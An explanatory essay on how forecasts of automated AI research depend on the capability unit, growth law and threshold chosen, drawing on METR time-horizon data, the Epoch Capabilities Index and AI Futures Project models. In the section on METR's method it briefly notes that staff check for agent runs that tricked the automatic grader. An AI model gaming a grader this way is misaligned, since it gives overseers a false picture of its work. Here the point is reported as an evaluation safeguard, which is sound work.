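# How the choice of capability unit changes extrapolated dates for automated AI research

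## What goes into a forecast date

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and sort through results as they build the next ones. Forecasters try to estimate when AI will be able to do this work without people, which they call the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D). Many take a measure of AI ability that has risen fairly steadily, extend the trend, and note the date when it reaches a level they think represents automation.

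Forecast dates differ even among people who work closely together. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a median date for the full automation of coding at a leading AI company. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and used the same mathematical model. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030 because they chose different inputs for it.

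A two-year gap matters here because companies have written the automation of AI research into their safety rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats autonomous AI R&D as a capability that calls for stronger safeguards, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI that does research speeds up the development of its successors. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically, and give this loop as their example of how it could accelerate.

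The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what leading models can do, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated R&D. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make human AI researchers dispensable in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the rest of their argument held but the date were 2035, there would be years to try slower remedies.

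### The ingredients and the formula

Every forecast of this kind starts from a milestone, the event that the forecaster wants to date. The forecaster then picks a capability unit, the scale used to express a model's ability, and establishes the best models' current value on it and how fast that value is rising. The forecaster must also judge whether and how that rate will change, an assumption called the growth law, and what value of the unit would mean that the milestone has arrived, which is called the threshold.

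If the quantity rises by the same amount every year, the waiting time is the distance left divided by the rate:

waiting time = (threshold − present value) ÷ growth per year

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the leading models at 161 points and their growth at 15 points a year. Suppose a forecaster expects AI research to be automated when models reach 191 points, a figure invented for this example. The leading models would need to gain 30 points, which would take about two years at that rate.

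Other quantities grow by the same factor in each period, which is exponential growth. The natural measure of speed is then the doubling time, and the distance to the threshold is a number of doublings:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the present value must double to reach the threshold. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 5 hours, and the threshold is a working month of 160 hours. The threshold is 32 times the present value, or five doublings away. Reaching it would take 35 months if task length doubles every seven months, or 20 months if it doubles every four.

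Some authors instead give the rate as a yearly growth factor, which is 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's measurements from early 2026, contrasts an older pace of about threefold a year with a newer one of about tenfold. These correspond to doubling times of about seven and three and a half months, respectively.

The same arithmetic can also predict a value for a given date. In January 2026, when the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a prediction for the end of the year, the best model succeeded about half the time on five-hour software tasks. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early March METR had estimated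 about 12 hours for a newer model.

That episode also shows how imprecisely a forecaster may know the present value. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, dates extrapolated from the two ends of the interval differ by about two years. Measurement has not become easier since. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the words "getting harder to measure".

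Both formulas assume a growth law chosen in advance. Under superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, the second formula gives a date that is too late. Past data can show which law has fitted so far, but the forecaster still has to decide whether it will continue to hold.

### The milestones

Forecasters use at least four milestones for automated AI research, and some have similar names but refer to different events. The AI Futures Project set out exact tests for three of them in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025).

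An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test is a thought experiment in which the AI is brought back to the present day, replaces every human coder at the company, and can use 5% of the company's computing power. The AI qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. People could still add something at that point, because the test compares AI alone with humans alone.

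Besides coding, research requires choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher in this skill. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Sarma and colleagues define a related milestone by the share of the work that AI can do. It is reached when systems can automate all or nearly all of the AI R&D process. The word "nearly" leaves room for dispute, since the last few per cent of the process may be the hardest to automate. Unlike the SAR test, this definition sets no standard of quality, so a company could meet it with a very large number of automated researchers who are only adequate.

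Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, not only AI research. Under the operational definition, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to automate them all at once, since there may not be enough computing power to run so many copies.

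The choice among these milestones changes the date. In the December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model and evidence to give a median of 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. If one newspaper reported that he expected "automation" in 2030 and another reported 2031, readers would wrongly think the two dates conflicted.

The gap can be far larger in surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute part of the difference to the second question's requirement that businesses actually deploy the machines. They also estimate that different phrasings of the same milestone shift the forecast by ten to 15 years.

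Company predictions often come without a test for whether they have come true. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to work out what would count as powerful AI before it can argue that the prediction is unlikely to come true. Forecast dates can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has dated its milestones on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove those dates wrong.

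### Five units

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. When the horizon doubles, the AI can complete tasks twice as long at the same reliability. The hours describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

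The research group Epoch AI produces the ECI by fitting one score to a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. A single point doesn't correspond to any particular skill, so points can be interpreted only by comparison. In mid-2026, for example, the leading models were gaining about 15 points a year.

Arena ratings come from people who see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, whatever their scores.

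Effective compute measures what goes into a model by multiplying the computing power used in training by the gains from better algorithms. It is counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A company can gain one order of magnitude by using ten times the computing power, making its algorithms ten times as efficient, or combining smaller gains in both.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. At 1x the AI makes no difference, and at 2x people do in one week what used to take two. Forecasters have to specify which work the factor covers. Lifland and colleagues stress in their November update that speeding up overall AI progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making a company's employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

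### Thresholds and anchors

The forecaster has to choose which value on each of these scales corresponds to the Automated Coder or any other milestone, because the scales don't include one. The case for choosing a particular value depends on an anchor, which is evidence that ties a value on the scale to something in the world, such as a job that AI has done without people.

Without an anchor linking time horizons to real work, a forecast date can be uncertain by years. METR says its test tasks are tidier than most real work and need less of the background knowledge that an established employee has, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day's office work. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo was unsure whether automation would require an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, a difference of a little over ten doublings.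 Even at a fast pace of four months per doubling, those take about three and a half years.

When forecasters revise their thresholds, readers can mistake the new date for news about AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because he shortened the doubling time from five and a half months to four and lowered the threshold from three years of human work to one. The shorter doubling time reflects a new reading of the trend, but the lower threshold reflects a new opinion about what the milestone requires and would have brought the date forward even if no model had improved.

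Uplift has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A threshold in uplift is easier to defend because the unit already describes how much work people get done with AI. Lifland and colleagues came to prefer uplift for this reason in August 2026, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure. AI companies also hold much of the best evidence on uplift. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

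### A worked forecast

The August 2026 update contains a forecast small enough to check by hand. It uses Kokotajlo's median estimates and extrapolates coding uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means AI provides no help.

| Ingredient | Choice |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder |
| Unit | coding uplift minus 1 |
| Present value | 2x, so 1 |
| Rate | one doubling every 5 months |
| Growth law | exponential |
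| Threshold | 20x, so 19 |

The value must grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 19). At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues report for this calculation.

The 20x threshold is weakly grounded. Nobody has observed a company at 20x, and the figure was reduced from the 32x that the group's larger model produces for the Automated Coder in its median case. The present value is also uncertain. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average, while a METR study measured between 1.04x and 1.2x, which is probably too low. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives September 2027 if the present value is 4x instead of 2x, and May 2029 if it is 1.2x.

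## Why the same progress gives different dates on different scales

Kokotajlo's forecast treats coding uplift as a quantity that doubles, while other forecasts treat an index score as a quantity that rises by a certain number of points a year. Extrapolating either one to a date requires the distances between models as well as their order, so a leaderboard's ranking alone gives no basis for a date.

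### Rankings, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how freely one can relabel their values without changing what they mean. Perrier (2025) applies this classification to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. The classification has three levels, leaving aside scales that only name categories.

| Scale | Relabelling that preserves the meaning | Example in AI |
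|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a above 0 | a fitted capability score, if the model behind it holds |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a above 0 | training time, energy use |

The Celsius scale is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because 0 degrees is only the freezing point of water. Task length in hours is measured on a ratio scale, since zero hours means no time at all.

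Extending a straight line requires at least an interval scale. The waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the yearly gain, and relabelling x as ax + b multiplies both by a, so the date stays the same. Counting doublings requires a ratio scale. Switching from hours to minutes doesn't change the doubling time, but adding 10 to each value would turn 1, 4 and 16 into 11, 14 and 26, which no longer grow by a constant factor.

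The position of a scale's zero can change the date in a real forecast. Kokotajlo's date of May 2028 came from assuming that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 starts at 1 and uplift starts at 2, so the same monthly gain is half as large a share of uplift, which currently doubles every ten months. If uplift keeps doubling at that pace, it takes 3.3 doublings, or 33 months, to go from 2x to 20x, and the date becomes May 2029. The two dates are a year apart even though both calculations use the same present value, current speed and threshold.

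### One series, two dates

Suppose the best AI could complete 1-hour tasks in the first year, 4-hour tasks in the second and 16-hour tasks in the third. The threshold is 1,024 hours, a little over six months of full-time work.

Task length quadruples each year, so a forecaster who plots its logarithm gets a straight line. Extending that line takes task length from 16 hours to the 1,024-hour threshold in three years. Another forecaster plots plain hours and extends a line through the last two points. Task length rose by 12 hours in the latest year, and at that rate the remaining 1,008 hours take 84 years.

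Both charts rank the three years in the same order. The past data give some reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, since a line through the first two points in plain hours would have predicted 7 hours for the third year instead of 16. But some order-preserving change of scale will make any series that keeps rising perfectly straight, and the data don't limit how that scale stretches or shrinks above the highest value so far.

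### Units that agree so far

Few forecasters would extend plain hours in a straight line after seeing that series. Choosing a unit is harder when the trend looks straight in two different units over the years with data.

If capability measured in a first unit, u, rises steadily at r per year and the threshold is D above the present value, the waiting time is D ÷ r years. The second unit is v = f(u), where f is a smooth function that always increases.

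A second forecaster plots v and extends its current slope, drawing what mathematicians call the tangent. By the chain rule, v is now rising at f′ × r per year, where f′ is the slope of f at the present value. If this forecaster converts the threshold exactly, v has to rise by f(u + D) − f(u), which is approximately f′D + ½f″D². Here f″ measures how sharply f bends. Dividing the distance by the speed gives:

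waiting time in v ≈ D ÷ r + (f″ ÷ 2f′) × D² ÷ r

The last term is the disagreement between the two forecasters. It is zero when f is a straight line. The forecast in v is later if f bends upwards and earlier if f bends downwards. The disagreement grows with the square of the distance to the threshold, so doubling that distance quadruples it.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as 1 divided by its loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, and finds that accuracy rises as the 1/20th power of training compute. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, accuracy rises by about 12% a year. Over any three years, accuracy stays within about 1.5% of a straight line, so noisy measurements would easily hide the curve. For a threshold three orders of magnitude of compute away, a forecaster who counts orders of magnitude predicts 3 years, while one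 who extends accuracy in a straight line at its current rate predicts 3.6. For a threshold six orders of magnitude away, the forecasts are 6 years and 8.6.

Applied to accuracy, the formula gives approximate values of 3.5 and 8.1 years. It leaves out higher-order terms, so it works only when the curve bends gently. For task lengths, the tangent in plain hours takes 45 years to reach the threshold, but the formula gives nine.

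### The dispute over emergent abilities

Changing the scale can also create an apparent jump, and AI researchers have argued since 2022 about how many jumps arise that way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. If they were right, a smooth trend could miss the arrival of an important research skill.

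In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule could produce the jump. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only when all five tokens of an answer are right, the score is about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

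They tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jump became a gradual improvement, although the models' outputs were the same. On a larger set of problems, small models that had seemed unable to do the task succeeded slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced an "emergent" ability in image-processing networks by counting only the images whose reconstruction error fell below a cutoff.

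Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump was an artefact, and later experiments have found some that survive a change of scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the right answer and by squared error. All three measures began to improve only after training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. The 2023 argument explains many of the early reports but doesn't rule out real jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence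 as stronger if it survives changes of scoring rule, test questions and prompt, and a check of the mechanism inside the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting. Even if an employer cares only about fully correct work, a forecaster can extrapolate the smoother score and convert the employer's threshold to it. If a milestone requires 90% of five-token answers to be entirely right, the per-token accuracy p has to reach about 0.98. This conversion assumes that errors are independent, an assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false and use only as an approximation.

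### The case that capability has no natural axis

The conversion between units is known in these examples, but it may not exist for general capability. Perrier points out that one AI may beat another at some tasks and lose at others, which would make even a single ranking doubtful.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob objects to extending trends in ordinary benchmark scores, because how much a point means depends on which tasks the designers chose. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 mathematics problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. Vaintrob would still use such scores to rank models roughly or to record milestones.

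Combining many benchmarks does not remove the difficulty. Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. That spacing comes from the method's assumption, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its capability rises. On the standard curve, raising a score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two.

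Scales with different spacing can fit the same test results. In the simplest model that places AIs and tasks on a shared scale, the odds that an AI with capability C solves a task of difficulty D are e^(C − D) to 1. If X = e^C and Y = e^D, the probability of success is X ÷ (X + Y). The two versions make identical predictions, but each extra point of C multiplies X by about 2.7, so steady growth in C is exponential growth in X. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the general form of this objection, which is that any order-preserving change to the fitted scores yields an equally valid model. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), some researchers answer that differences in C are meaningful because they translate into odds of success. Those odds apply to test questions, however, and a forecaster still has to connect success on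 the questions to research ability.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) focuses on the link between test scores and ability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. A loose link between test and ability is enough to support a ranking, but a rate of growth requires a link almost as reliable as a physical law.

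Lewis applies this to time horizons using METR's measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to task length, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this implausible result, though equal ratios of task length may not be equally hard steps either.

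The case against the ECI is less clear-cut. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their bare ranks, and concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another plausible one would not change the broad picture. The more serious weakness is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without it, the data determine only the order of the scores and not the spacing between them, so a steady trend could hide a slowdown or an acceleration. The high correlation offers forecasters limited reassurance, because it describes only the models already tested, and the disagreement between two scales grows with the square of the distance beyond them.

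Lewis thinks that extrapolating a unit to a chosen threshold does not avoid the problem, because only the threshold then connects the extrapolation to what people care about.

### Justifying a scale by what it predicts

A forecaster can accept that every order-preserving scale is formally valid and still have reason to prefer one. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* takes this position and defends the logarithm of effective compute because it gives the simplest description of the evidence. On that scale, success rates on different tests follow symmetrical S-curves of similar width. Most tests go from barely solved to nearly solved as effective compute grows by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. Without the logarithm, the curves would be lopsided and their widths would vary enormously.

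A reader of that post objected that test designers help create the pattern by choosing problems that current models can partly solve and trying to keep the test from becoming too easy too soon. More than one scale also gives a simple trend. Forethought's accuracy is a simple power of compute, and extending it in a straight line gives later dates.

The other way to justify a scale is to link it to outcomes. Vaintrob is more comfortable with units that directly estimate something in the world, such as time horizons, uplift or AI agents' profits. According to a commenter on Lewis's post, engineers handle similar problems by listing the outcomes they need to predict and the quantities they can measure, building a model that connects the two, and continually testing it.

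This is a good answer for the narrower purpose of dating automated research. A forecaster needs only a unit that grows predictably and an anchor for the threshold, not the one true scale of intelligence. Lewis's objection applies most strongly to the anchor. Early thermometers had a comparable problem, since mercury and alcohol expand differently and thermometers using them disagreed. Scientists eventually settled on a common scale by refining theory and measurement together, but they could check it against freezing and boiling points, and Lewis sees few equivalents for AI.

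Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people already care about money and jobs. Money also has a true zero, but we can't tell from that how long a trend in it will last. Another commenter on the post noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

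## Time horizons as a measure of AI

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to describe AI ability in hours of human work. Hours are easier to relate to a job than points on an index.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

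METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed their attempts at the tasks. They made about 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, so a task that one person finished in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours, rather than the five that an arithmetic mean would give. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timings.

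AI agents then attempted the same tasks. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and use other tools. Each agent made about eight attempts at every task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR now runs six attempts per task, and its staff check for runs where the agent tricked the automatic grader instead of doing the work.

The researchers next fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. If t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is:

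chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same kind of S-shaped logistic curve for the ECI, but estimates difficulty from the AIs' own results instead of using the logarithm of human time.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, which would give the model a one-in-three chance of completing a two-hour task.

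Across the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and both doubled at almost the same pace. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on tasks so long that it usually fails them, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

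A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend since 2019

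To turn horizons into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave one doubling every 207 days.

Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month, counted as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In a later note, Kwa gives 2030 as the date from the straight line. Starting from o3 itself gives an earlier date, because o3 was above the line. It was 6.5 doublings short of a month, which at 207 days per doubling would take until December 2028.

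The individual horizons are much less certain than the slope. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast dates would move by only about two years. Such an error shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings.

This defence doesn't cover errors that grow with task length. If METR overestimates how long people need for the longest tasks, recent models look better than they are and the trend line is too steep. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more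 skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

### How the measured pace changed

The trend appeared faster with later models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

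In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The doubling time now depended on both the tasks and the period:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
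|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the longest period, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the later periods, the revision lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

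Revising the tasks moves a forecast by about half a year, even with the same models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, at 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 on the new ones. If the trend since 2023 continues from there, a one-month horizon is 846 days away on the original tasks and 650 on the new ones.

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in the new set as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

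Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says the update added much longer tasks, and that the times people need for them are mostly estimates. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, fits this pace. It was just under five hours, and reaching 40 hours 11 months later would take about three doublings, or one roughly every 3.6 months. The close match may be partly luck, because the tasks changed in between.

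A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had inferred the same pace from Time Horizon 1.1 and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. The November figure shows no clear slowdown. It shows no further acceleration either, since 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had measured for models released since 2024.

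### Equal doublings and unequal steps

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

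The spline was close to straight over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. In that region, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend was more than a quirk of the data by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

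A flat region matters for the doubling time. Suppose AI ability, measured on the difficulty scale, rises by r per month, and each doubling of human time adds s to a task's difficulty. Then:

doubling time of the horizon = s ÷ r

If ability grows steadily, the doubling time stays constant only where s is constant. Suppose the horizon normally doubles every six months, and s falls to a quarter of its usual value between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would then double every six weeks in that range and cross it in about six months instead of nearly two years. A forecaster who measured the trend during those six months would badly overestimate how fast the horizon would grow afterwards.

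METR's published chart shows no such leap. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the AIs' abilities, before conversion into minutes, nearly match METR's horizons after a simple rescaling. METR's method may therefore have been measuring general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their horizons differ from METR's mainly for GPT-4-era models and are almost the same for the strongest models.

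That is reassuring about the past, but a forecaster still has to convert future ability into hours. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relation between task length and difficulty continues beyond them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. If difficulty rose half as fast with task length in that range, the same growth would take ten months. If difficulty rose twice as fast, it would take more than three years.

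### Which horizon would mean automation?

Forecasters who use time horizons have proposed thresholds for automated AI research ranging from a month of human work to several years. The case for a month assumes that longer projects can be divided up. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a year-long research project can also be split up, AI that can handle month-long pieces could complete it by dividing the work among many copies.

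However, dividing up a project makes reliability more important. Suppose a year-long project consists of 12 month-long pieces, and a failure in any of them ruins the whole. With an 80% chance of success on each piece, the project succeeds 7% of the time. For the project to succeed half the time, each piece would need about a 94% chance of success. Real teams notice some failures and try again, which helps, but the GPT-5 results suggest a limit, because repeated attempts don't help with tasks at which a model always fails.

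Some research is also hard to divide into parts. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. A threshold of one or three years allows for projects in which early results change the later plan.

METR also bases its task times on people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. A month of work for an experienced employee could therefore correspond to a horizon of five to 18 months on METR's scale. This is a better reason for a threshold of about a year than the fact that a year is a round number, though the evidence comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation.

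The choice of success rate can matter as much as the choice of length. Kwa writes in a note for METR that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to detect. With a β of 1, an agent's 98% horizon is 49 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so requiring a one-month horizon at 98% is equivalent to requiring a horizon of about four years at 50%.

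Nobody can yet directly check an estimate of a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with almost none of them faulty. People may not reach 99% reliability themselves. In the 2025 paper's two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, although Kwa says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

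Perhaps no finite time horizon is the right threshold for automated AI research. An AI that could do everything people can would have at least a 50% chance of success on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa thinks this is a good argument and concludes that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. In the AI Futures Project's model, different assumptions about that acceleration move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

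A very long horizon also might not show that AI can do research unaided. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a person along the way, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Results on these tasks can't show which, so every proposed threshold for automated research depends on a judgement about how research work is organised.

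### Dates from one starting point

The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update. It assumes that the 80% horizon is five times shorter, as in the 2025 paper, and that growth stays exponential. A working year is 12 months of 167 hours. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release would make every date somewhat earlier.

| Threshold | 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 50% success, doubling every 207 days |
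|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | July 2027 | March 2028 | January 2028 |
| 1 year | July 2028 | April 2029 | February 2030 |
| 3 years | January 2029 | October 2029 | December 2030 |
| 100 years | July 2030 | April 2031 | November 2033 |

At the faster pace, raising the time-horizon threshold from a month to three years delays the date by about a year and a half, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another eight months. At the older, slower pace, with a doubling time of 207 days, the same increase in the threshold delays the date by almost three years.

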